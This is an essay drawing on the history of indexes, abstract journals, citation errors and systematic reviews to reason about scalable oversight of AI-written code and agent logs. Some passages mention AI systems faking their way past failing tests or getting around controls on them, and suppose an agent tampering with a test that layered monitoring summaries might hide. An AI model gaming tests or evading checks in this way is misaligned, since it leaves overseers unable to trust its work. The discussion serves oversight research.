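# Historical responses to information overload as evidence for scalable oversight

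## The two problems: too much to read and too much to check

AI systems now write most of the new software at the leading AI laboratories, and they write it faster than the engineers can read it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the task of keeping a reliable check on what AI systems do when people can inspect only a small part of it, or when the systems outperform people. The shortage of readers, at least, is an old problem. Scholars have complained since antiquity of information overload, which means having more material to read or check than time, memory and tools allow. They responded with notes, indexes, abstracts, assistants, referees (experts who judge a manuscript before publication) and close examination of samples. Some of these remedies caught errors and others only helped people get through the material, and most have been in use long enough to leave evidence of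 which did which.

### How much code, and who reads it

The figures on AI-written code come from the companies themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, put the share of new code that AI writes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 75 percent or more. Google (2026) gave 75 percent for its own new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and added that engineers approve it. Anthropic gives the fullest account in *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged, meaning accepted into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines measures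 quantity, not quality. The caveat matters less for oversight, because reviewers have to read the code whatever its quality.

The volume then grew again, in both code and research. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that about 2,500 changes a day landed in Anthropic's main code repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) produce more than three days of research output for every human workday.

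Anthropic expects human review to "become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it. Later in the same document, it says review already "has become a new bottleneck", which looks like the better description. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that did not speed up limit the overall gain. For example, if a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, writing it eight times faster cuts the total from five hours to an hour and a half, which is a little over three times faster. Even if the writing were instantaneous, the whole job would be only five times faster, because the review would still take an hour.

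Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Coding agents removed that advantage. Ordinary software firms report the strain too. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the single biggest bottleneck for 45 percent of them, and 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26 percent felt very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to benefit from all three results.

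The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer reads everything, and Wang describes the checks it uses instead. Claude runs the tests on its own work, and a second agent reads the change afresh. Once the author opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the change), several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate pass looks for security flaws. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one, or nobody. After the merge, the team releases the change gradually and keeps a quick way to undo it.

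### Too hard to judge, too plentiful to read

The term "scalable oversight" covers two different problems, and published definitions tend to emphasize one or the other. Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Bodkin and colleagues paraphrase the problem described there as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI models, so the constraint is the overseer's time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) instead wrote of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". An overseer of such a system could have unlimited time and still fail because they had no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

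For example, someone who knows no Chinese cannot check a translation from Chinese, however much time she has. She needs help judging it, such as a second translator who points out doubtful passages. Someone who reads Chinese well can check one page but not forty thousand, so she needs a way to decide which pages to read, or a way to read them with less effort.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Their reasoning is presumably that difficulty becomes a problem only when the output is beyond the best available reader, while volume becomes a problem as soon as there is more output than the reader has time to read, even if it is ordinary code. Reviewers can also miss obvious flaws in code they do not read. The failures on their list include half-finished implementations and misread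 requirements, which a competent engineer would spot on reading the code.

Researchers looked for signs that reviewers were giving code less attention in public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 percent more code by the end. People still reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no detectable AI use, but human comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46 percent of the 2024 rate. On changes with detectable AI use, they fell to 36 percent. Combining the growth in code with the fall in comment rates suggests that the total number of comments stayed about level or rose somewhat, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more lines. This estimate is rough because the code figure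 is a median across contributors, while the comment figures pool all the changes.

Among accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share of changes with any human review fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. Cleaner code attracts fewer comments, as does code that an automated reviewer has already tidied. These are less worrying explanations of the same data, but neither explains the drop in human review among these accounts.

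So volume probably does arrive first, but the two problems may not stay separate. If one change takes an expert a week to judge, the expert has less time to review others, so difficulty makes the shortage of time worse. And people who stop reading lose the knowledge they need to judge. An engineer who can follow the code now but has too little time to read it may find the same code hard to follow next year. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library, in which using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of that codebase.

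The historical record is mostly about the problem of having too much to read. An early modern scholar could have understood most of the books he didn't have time for.

### What overload consists of

Overload depends on how much there is to read relative to the resources for reading it, and either can change. *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, by the Harvard historian Ann Blair (2003), describes scholars who had too many books and too few resources, "notably of time, memory or money". Printing increased the number of books, but *Too Much to Know* (Blair, 2011) notes that scholars in antiquity and the Middle Ages already had the same complaint and several of the tools, and that printing spread the experience to many more readers from the mid-fifteenth century. In 1255, the encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais blamed the multitude of books, the shortness of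 time and his slippery memory. The blog eve.gd lists further complaints from Blair's book, including Leibniz's in 1680 about "that horrible mass of books which keeps on growing".

Overload also depends on how much people expect to read or check. Petrarch kept a list of some forty favorite books and looked into others only to explore. In a 1614 guide to reading, the Jesuit Francesco Sacchini told young men to reread the books they knew from their teachers and leave new ones alone. A student who followed that advice would not have been overloaded. Conrad Gesner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance" seventy years earlier, when fewer books were in print, because he had set out in the 1540s to catalogue all known books. Similarly, an engineer who must vouch for every line is overwhelmed by an amount of code that would not trouble a colleague who answers only for whether the product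 works.

Blair observes that the sense of having too many books led people to produce many more, often very large ones, to remedy the problem. Adrien Baillet warned in 1685 that the growing number of books could bring back the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. As a safeguard, he offered a collection of judgments on learned authors, which ran to nine volumes and was still only half finished. Automated code review shows something of the same tendency to create more material. InfoQ mentions one pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

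Blair groups the remedies into four operations: storing, sorting, selecting and summarizing. Storing keeps what someone has read in a form that outlasts memory, such as notes on paper. Sorting arranges the stored material under subject headings or alphabetically so that people can find it again. Selecting means deciding what to read and how closely; in 1612, Francis Bacon advised readers to taste some books, swallow others and chew only a few. Summarizing replaces a longer text with a shorter one, such as an excerpt, an abstract or a review article.

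Delegation and sampling belong with these four. Delegation means giving part of the reading, judging or checking to another person, a group or a machine. Blair's scholars already did this when they worked from notes that someone else had taken. Sampling means examining some items closely to learn about the rest. Unlike a scholar selecting the best books, an auditor who samples wants items that are typical of the ones nobody will open. Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal, in which engineers explain a chosen piece of work to an independent examiner, is partly a sampling method.

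### Finding and checking

Most of these tools helped people find and use texts. Few were meant to detect errors, and the comparison with AI oversight depends on distinguishing these two purposes.

Blair traced one reader through a surviving copy of the 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages*, a collection of proverbs. The printed book had an index of 257 headings in no useful order. The frustrated reader numbered the headings and put them in alphabetical order by hand, making an index to the index. This helped with finding proverbs, but not with checking whether they were quoted correctly. Baillet's judgments come closer to checking, since he wanted to separate the books worth saving from the books to throw out. But he judged books by their usefulness, and a useful book can be full of mistakes.

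A reviewer in Books & Culture noted that Blair's book does not address how readers of the period could know that a book was what it claimed to be and was by the author whose name it carried. That omission is no fault in a history of how scholars managed information, but it means that much of the best-documented history is about finding information rather than checking it. The success of indexes over several centuries is therefore no evidence that they catch errors.

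Finding tools can still help with checking when they include source references that lead the reader from a summary or an index back to the exact place in the original. A page number makes the check possible, but someone has to look up the passage to carry it out.

The same distinction applies to software teams. Wang says code review has two purposes: to find and fix problems before they reach users, and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. A tool that summarizes long changes helps engineers understand the code. It may or may not help them find problems, and their satisfaction with the summaries doesn't show whether it does.

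### Five questions to ask of any method

1. What share of the errors does it catch? The remainder is the miss rate, the share of real errors that a checker fails to find, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many errors there were. Most published figures measure something else. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rises from 16 to 54 percent with automated review, which shows that someone or something is commenting more often. Wang reports that between June and September 2026 the share of Claude Code changes that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 percent while the number of changes more than doubled. At exactly 40 percent and exactly double, the team would have undone a fifth more changes than before, and only errors that somebody noticed enter the count at all. *When AI builds itself* comes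 nearer to a catch rate: looking back, Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those were bugs that had already got past the company's engineers, so the third is a measure of what the machine adds to the people. It leaves open how many bugs both would miss.

2. Does it lead back to the original? A reader who doubts a summary needs some way to reach the text behind it. Without one, the only choice is to trust the summary or to redo the work.

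3. Do corrections reach those who relied on the error? A software team can withdraw a faulty change for every user at once, which no printer could do with copies already sold. AI research is less forgiving than ordinary software here. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw that gets into a trained model may be undetectable, and that removing it means training the model again.

4. How does its cost grow with volume? Reading everything costs twice as much when there is twice as much to read. An index costs its maker a good deal once and then serves any number of readers, and the size of a useful random sample depends very little on the size of the pile. Methods with a person at every step come under pressure first. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, has human engineers "owning final approval" of the company's code, but in the process that Wang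 describes, the classifier can wave a low-risk change through with no human approval. The team's stated goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author.

5. Does it hold when producers gain by fooling it? Early modern printers knew that indexes sold books. Blair found title pages that boasted of a "most complete" or "corrected" index, now and then in books where the index had failed to appear. A method that works well on honest slips may do badly against a producer who learns where the checker looks. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases of AI systems that faked their way past failing tests or got around the controls on them, so an overseer cannot assume that the errors in the pile are all honest ones.

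## Abstracts, citations and the errors that summaries pass on

### One abstract journal and its writers

By the nineteenth century, chemists were publishing new results in journals, and excerpts and indexes of books did little to help readers learn what had just appeared in another country. Abstract journals met this need by printing a short summary of each new article with a reference to the original. *Chemisches Zentralblatt* began doing this for chemistry in Leipzig in 1830 and printed about 400 abstracts in its first year. *Chemical Abstracts*, which the American Chemical Society launched in 1907, grew far larger, and its history gives an idea of how much work it takes to summarize a whole science.

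An official history, the American Chemical Society's *Chemical Abstracts Service*, records 129 volunteer chemists and 12,000 abstracts in 1907, the first year of *Chemical Abstracts*. The journal took 32 years to reach its first million abstracts, 18 more to reach the second million and eight to reach the third. By then, in the mid-1960s, it had more than 3,200 volunteers, about twenty-five times as many as at the start. Output over those eight years averaged 125,000 abstracts a year, roughly ten times the 1907 figure, though it was probably higher by the end. So the work doesn't seem to have become more efficient as it expanded, since a chemist still had to read each new paper.

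"Volunteer" is slightly misleading, because the journal paid these abstractors about 18 cents a line in 1979, according to *History of Abstracting at Chemical Abstracts Service* (2006) on the chemistry blog Depth-First. From the mid-1960s the service gradually replaced them with full-time staff, and it stopped using them in 1994. The blog quotes Dale Baker, who directed the service from 1958 to 1986, and his co-writers on two of the reasons. Computers had made a faster workflow possible, and higher subscription prices had brought in enough money to pay full-time chemists. Computers also did the routine fact checking, so the staff had more time to analyze the papers.

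Evan Crane, who edited the journal for 43 years, wrote that when funds ran short he mostly shortened the abstracts and kept covering every paper. He described the history of their length as a series of ups and downs, "with most of the emphasis on 'downs.'" This was the right choice for helping chemists find papers, because even a short abstract could lead them to one. But it served readers who relied on the abstract alone less well, because details of method and reservations about the result were presumably among the first things cut.

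### How often summaries misstate their sources

Counts of abstracts show how much literature was summarized, but not how accurately. The best evidence on accuracy comes from medicine, where authors write the abstracts of their own papers. This should be the easiest case, since authors know their own papers best.

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, took 44 research articles from each of six prominent medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner checked every figure and other piece of information in each abstract against the body of the article. An abstract failed if anything in it differed from the body or did not appear there. In all, 104 of the 264 abstracts failed, with rates ranging from 18 to 68 percent across the journals. Many of the discrepancies were trivial.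 One abstract described 42 consecutive patients where the article had 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. But another gave a 15-year survival rate of 48 percent where the article had 58 percent.

In an earlier randomized trial, Pitkin and Branagan gave authors who were revising their abstracts specific instructions about accuracy, but the instructions didn't help. Pitkin and colleagues concluded that journal staff would have to check each abstract line by line.

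An abstract can mislead even if every number in it matches the article. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 in which the treatment had made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. The conclusions of 58 percent of those 72 abstracts contained "spin", meaning any way of presenting the trial that made the treatment look beneficial despite the null result or drew attention away from that result.

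They also found spin in 50 percent of the articles' conclusions. In a sample of 72, the two rates are close enough to suggest that the abstracts mostly passed on a slant that the authors had put into the whole paper. A reader who checked the abstract against the article's conclusion would often have met the same slant. Spin was less common in the results sections, at 29 percent, so it mattered which part of the article the reader checked.

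A citation is also a kind of summary, since it condenses a paper into a sentence. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked a total of 32,074 such sentences against their sources. About 16.9 percent were wrong in some way, and 8.0 percent seriously misrepresented the source. In one serious case, a paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. In a minor one, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients.

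The exact figure is uncertain because individual studies vary so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Some of the errors are also minor, since many of the studies count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. But Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, recalculated the rate with a stricter definition of error and still got 14.5 percent. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, even though looking up a cited paper now takes a few clicks instead of a trip to the library. This suggests that effort is probably not the main thing that stops authors from checking.

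### How a hypothesis became a fact

One wrong citation in six would matter less if later authors went back to the original evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the support for one claim through the medical literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscle fibers of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them. Many specialists believed this, and at least 200 articles had said so.

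Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that addressed the claim. They contained 675 citations on the point. He then traced the citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. The 675 citations formed about 220,000 paths.

Only a handful of the papers contained original data on whether the protein was present. The four that became authorities all supported the claim and came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data. They gave no count of how many fibers were affected, and their tests could not reliably distinguish the protein from its precursor. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 and five or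 fewer in the other seven. Such biopsies typically contain thousands of fibers. The laboratory behind the supporting papers had itself found two of the molecules in regenerating muscle in other diseases, which made them look much less specific to this one.

Later authors gave 94 percent of their citations to the four supporting papers and 6 percent to the six critical ones. They left out the critical data, though nobody had published a rebuttal of it.

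The claim spread mainly through review articles. Sixty-three percent of all citation paths passed through a single review, and 95 percent passed through four reviews by one research group. None of these reviews contained new data on the claim. Greenberg calls this amplification, because the apparent support grows while the evidence stays the same. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold and the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold. The second figure exaggerates the growth of belief, since each new citation can create many new paths. Even so, there were only 28 critical paths by 2007.

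The claim also changed as later papers cited it. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage, though no experiment had confirmed this. Of 37 citations on this question of timing, nine were to papers that made no statement about it. Another paper had found none of the precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

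The errors also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all of which had won funding. Eight of the nine contained the same kinds of distortion, sometimes as the justification for the proposed research.

Greenberg then ran a simulation to measure the effect of the omissions. He made each paper that supported the claim also cite the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked as authorities alongside the supporting ones. So selective citation was enough to produce the one-sided picture, even without the misquotations.

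Greenberg did no experiments on muscle, so the claim could still be true. He also studied only one network, and it might have been unusually bad. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied his method to two of the most familiar numbers in environmental science, that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. They assembled 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data, and 60 to 80 percent of the citation paths ended in documents with no data or without the number at all. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40 percent figure, but the report does not contain that figure.

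Tracing the citations to their sources did not settle the matter either. The most cited source, a United Nations database, has data, but its figures on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries and have hardly changed since 1995. When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from the available models and datasets, they got ranges of 18 to 50 percent for grain and 45 to 90 percent for water. Both familiar numbers fall within these ranges, so they aren't refuted, but the data don't support such precise figures.

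Puy and colleagues also found that a hedged figure became firm along about 9 percent of the paths and a firm figure became hedged along about 8 percent, so summaries do not always drift toward certainty. In Greenberg's network, claims only became firmer. The difference may be that researchers there had something to gain from a firmer claim, while hardly anyone has a stake in whether irrigation takes 70 percent or "about 70 percent".

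### Garfield's remedy and the retracted paper

Long before Greenberg's study, Eugene Garfield's *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955) proposed countering uncritical citing with an index that would list, under each paper, all the later papers that cited it. American lawyers had used such an index, *Shepard's Citations*, since 1873, because a lawyer who relies on a precedent needs to know how later courts have treated it. Garfield thought that a thorough scientist would make the same check if it were quick. He considered the index worth compiling even if its only effect were "minimizing the citation of poor data".

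The plan also saved labor, because a subject index needs trained people to read every article, whereas a citation index uses the references that authors have already written. Garfield called the authors "an army of indexers". He tested the plan by hand, searching more than 500 later articles in one journal for citations of a famous article about stress by Hans Selye, and found 23. The standard medical index listed none of the 23 under "Adaptation", Selye's own term, so the citation search found related work that a search under that heading would have missed.

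However, Garfield noticed that many of the references in the same 23 articles gave the reader little information because they had no page number, and that several of the articles listed Selye's paper without mentioning it in the text. A citation index would lead the reader to all of these articles equally.

Retracted papers are a good test of whether scientists check what has happened to a paper before citing it, because a retraction is official and anyone who looks the paper up can find it. Scientists who checked would rarely cite a retracted paper as sound. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 percent, mentioned the retraction. Retraction also made no difference to where in an article authors cited the paper.

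That result leaves out the authors who saw the notice and dropped the citation, so it doesn't show that retraction has no effect. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, and 0.47 times as many two years afterwards. So retraction removes well over half of the citations one would otherwise expect, and those that remain seldom carry a warning. Some may be harmless passing mentions, but the reader still can't tell from them that the source has been withdrawn.

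The best-known exception is Andrew Wakefield's article linking the MMR vaccine to autism. Hsiao and Schneider summarize earlier research which found that 72 percent of the article's citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged its retraction. Newspapers covered the case for years, which probably did more to warn authors than any index did.

A tool called the Feet of Clay Detector now searches reference lists for retracted papers, and its creator has posted comments on more than 1,700 articles that cite them. This is close to what Garfield had in mind, except that it doesn't depend on a conscientious author. Citations to retracted papers are less useful for predicting which articles are themselves unsound. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked 10.5 million papers by how many retracted papers they cited, and journals later retracted only nine of the top 1,000. Of all the papers that journals later retracted,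 84 percent cited no retracted work.

### What four layers of summary do to a qualification

Each layer of summary adds another chance to lose a qualification. Suppose that a study's result holds only for adults, and that anyone who summarizes it keeps this qualification with probability 0.9 if their source includes it. If an abstract summarizes the study, a review draws on the abstract, a textbook on the review and a newspaper on the textbook, the chance that the qualification reaches the newspaper is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. About a third of newspaper reports produced this way would make too broad a claim, even though the writer at each step usually keeps the qualification.

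Now suppose that an editor at each layer spot-checks one summary in five and restores the qualification if it is missing. The benefit depends on what she checks the summary against. If she uses the layer just below, she can repair only a loss from the last step, so the qualification's chance of surviving each layer rises from 0.9 to 0.92, and its chance of surviving four layers is 0.92⁴, or 0.72. If she uses the original study, she can also repair losses from earlier layers. If *K* is the probability that the qualification is present at one layer, the probability that it is present at the next is 0.9*K* + 0.2(1 − 0.9*K*), which gives 0.79 after four layers.

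| Layers of summary | No checks | One in five checked against the layer below | One in five checked against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The gap widens as layers are added. The qualification eventually disappears with checks against the layer below, but its chance of survival never falls below about 0.71 with checks against the original, however many layers there are. After four layers, a single round of one-in-five checks at the end gives a chance of 0.72 if the editor uses the original, which is about as good as checking every layer against the one below.

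The calculation assumes that checks never miss anything and that each layer's losses are independent of the others. Real checkers do miss things, so the gains are smaller. Real losses also tend to fall on the same qualifications, because a reservation that one writer finds awkward will seem awkward to the next. If half of all qualifications always survived and the other half survived each layer with probability 0.8, the average would still be 0.9 per layer. About 0.70 of all qualifications would survive four layers, slightly more than in the simple case, but only 0.41 of the vulnerable half would. Greenberg's network suggests that the vulnerable half may contain the evidence against the claim.

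### Summaries written by models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of loss in AI-written summaries. They had ten models summarize 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and had some of the models also summarize 100 full medical articles, for 4,900 summaries in total. They checked whether each summary made a broader claim than its source in any of three ways: dropping the group or quantity that a finding applied to, turning a past result ("was associated with") into a present truth ("is associated with"), or turning a finding into a recommendation.

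In one example, a trial found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. A model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

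Six of the ten models broadened claims significantly more often than the original abstracts had. Of the 100 medical abstracts that the newer models summarized, 80 made no broad claim. When simply asked for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of these 80, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when told to avoid inaccuracies, broadening 8 and keeping 90 percent of the narrower claims, which happens to match the 0.9 in the example above. ChatGPT-4o kept only 40 percent with the simple request, and at that rate two layers would leave about one in six.

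The instruction to avoid inaccuracies helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but made most of the other models worse. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. This somewhat resembles Pitkin's trial with human authors, where instructions about accuracy also failed. Nobody has a good explanation for why they should backfire in models, though Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely.

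Experts did better than the models on the full medical articles. Their short summaries of the same 100 articles, written for a medical newsletter, did not make significantly broader claims than the originals. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, these experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse. The measure is also strict, since it counts changes of tense, which often do no harm. And Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of their models in March 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that laboratories use now. The method would be easy to repeat on those models.

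AI laboratories have a particular reason to care about what gets lost across layers of summaries. The AI technique closest to the abstract journal is recursive summarization, in which a model summarizes batches of documents, then summarizes the summaries, until one text covers everything. OpenAI used it on whole books in 2021, and Anthropic has since used it to monitor large volumes of its models' activity. If each summary covers ten items, four layers reduce the records of 10,000 agent tasks to a single page, and five layers do the same for 100,000. A machine still has to read every record, but a person reads only one page in either case, which no staff of abstractors could have made possible.

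That page, the top summary, is also the only way information reaches her, whereas in Greenberg's network 63 percent of the paths went through one review. The most important fact for her may be that one agent in 10,000 tampered with a test. A summary of ten tasks is supposed to convey what they had in common, so it can easily leave out an odd event in one of them, and the event has to be included in four such summaries to reach her. Instructing the model to report anything suspicious should help, but only when the model recognizes something as suspicious.

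Source references would let the overseer check the page. Each sentence could link to the summary beneath it, and so on down to the exact lines in the original record, so that she could trace any doubtful statement in four steps. The links have to reach the record itself, since a link that stops at another summary repeats the problem that Puy and colleagues found with irrigation. They also have to point to a particular passage, because a link to a log of several thousand lines has the same problem as Garfield's references without page numbers. Somebody other than the summarizing model has to follow some of the links and confirm that the passage says what the summary claims, since about one in six of the precise references in medical papers is still wrong.

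Sometimes the original itself needs correcting. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that a collection of scientific papers used to train language models contains about 12,200 retracted ones, and that for 79 percent of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union law and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 percent of the time. The labels made the question easy, and an AI model did nearly all of the classifying in the study, so the exact numbers are less reliable than they look. But Gracia points out a gap in the usual advice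 to check the source, because a reader who compares an outdated answer with the original text will find that they agree. The reader also needs a link from the original to its correction, which is what Garfield wanted for science.

References can't help an overseer find omissions, because a fact that a summary leaves out has no sentence to attach a link to. Pitkin and colleagues noted the same limit in their method, which started from the abstract and could not reveal what was missing from it. To find omissions, an overseer has to open some of the original records and check whether anything important in them appears in the top-level summary. Without this check, she can use a layered summary to decide which originals to read, much as chemists used *Chemical Abstracts*, but she can't take a summary that reports no problems as evidence that the agents did nothing wrong.

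## Systematic reviews and meta-analysis

### Why medicine stopped trusting its experts

Authors in Greenberg's network left out papers that contradicted their claim, and their readers had no easy way to notice. Readers can spot such omissions only if review authors explain how they searched for papers and why they excluded some. Before the late 1980s, authors of medical reviews almost never did. Huth, who edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 1971 to 1990, recalls in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* (2008) that journals treated these authors as experts whose methods nobody needed to ask about. In the 1960s, the *Annals* asked a famous specialist to referee a review of research on blood flow in the brain. The specialist replied, "Don't bother with considering that review; I have never heard of the author." The *Annals* rejected the review, but a more eminent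 journal published it, and many later papers cited it.

*The medical review article* (Mulrow, 1987) assessed 50 reviews from four major medical journals against eight criteria. Most stated their purpose and conclusions clearly, but only one clearly described how its author had found, selected and validated the evidence. None met more than six criteria. Reviews published in 1996 were hardly better. *The medical review article revisited* (McAlister, Clark and colleagues, 1999) applied ten criteria to 158 of them. Two met all ten, and the median review met one.

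Reviews with poor methods can still give good advice. In 1992, Elliott Antman and colleagues tested whether they had done so for heart attacks by comparing 30 years of textbooks and review articles with the trial evidence available at the time (described in Rennie and Chalmers 2009, *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, James Lind Library). For each treatment, they recalculated the combined result of the randomized trials whenever a new one was published. More than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific cases, until 13 years after the trials could have shown that the drugs worked. The delay was ten years for antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming. Several experts also kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might have reduced it.

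In 1995 Iain Chalmers, a founder of the systematic review movement, told a House of Lords committee that five years after a review of the trials had shown the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* had called them unproven. The *Sunday Times* ran the story on its front page that weekend under the headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated manuals".

These delays may be obvious only in hindsight. A careful doctor in the 1970s had some reason to want a large trial before trusting the combined results of small ones, though probably not enough to justify waiting 13 years. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) found that two very large trials of clot-dissolving drugs in 1986 and 1988, with almost 29,000 patients between them, did not change what the smaller trials had already established.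 But *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) compares this success with another treatment, supposedly "effective, safe, simple", that turned out not to be.

### The written procedure

In a systematic review, researchers find, select and appraise studies by following a protocol they wrote in advance. The protocol states the question, the kinds of study they will accept and the outcomes they will compare. If they register it publicly before they begin, readers can see whether they later changed the rules to suit the results. For example, *Clinical effects of sodium–glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors combined with conventional therapy* (2026), a review of a class of diabetes drugs in heart-attack patients, had a registered protocol. It accepted only randomized trials in English, published by July 29, 2025, that compared the usual treatment with and without the drugs.

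Next, the reviewers search for papers, listing the databases and search terms they used so that others can repeat the search. Two people then decide separately which papers qualify. In *Efficacy of Adenosine in Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction*, the two reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and brought in a third when needed. Having two people helps less if they tend to misread the same papers, a problem known as correlated errors.

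The reviewers also check each trial for bias. They ask, for instance, whether doctors could have steered healthier patients toward the new drug, and whether the people measuring the results knew who had received it. They then combine the results if the trials are similar enough, and repeat the process when new trials appear.

Expert judgment still matters at several of these steps, especially writing the protocol and appraising bias. But a reader who suspects that the reviewers ignored an inconvenient trial can check the list of excluded studies to see why it was left out.

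### Averaging three trials

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. A simple average would give a trial of 50 patients as much weight as a trial of 5,000, so the usual method weights each trial by its precision. If a trial's estimate is *y* and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is *s*, its weight is *w* = 1/*s*². The pooled estimate is the sum of the *wy* values divided by the sum of the weights, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

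Suppose that three trials measure how far a drug reduces the death rate, in percentage points:

| Trial | Reduction (*y*) | Standard error (*s*) | Weight (1/*s*²) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4 | 0.0625 | −1.8 to 13.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| C | 3.5 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.4 to 7.4 |
| Pooled | 3.6 | 1.33 | 0.5625 | 0.9 to 6.2 |

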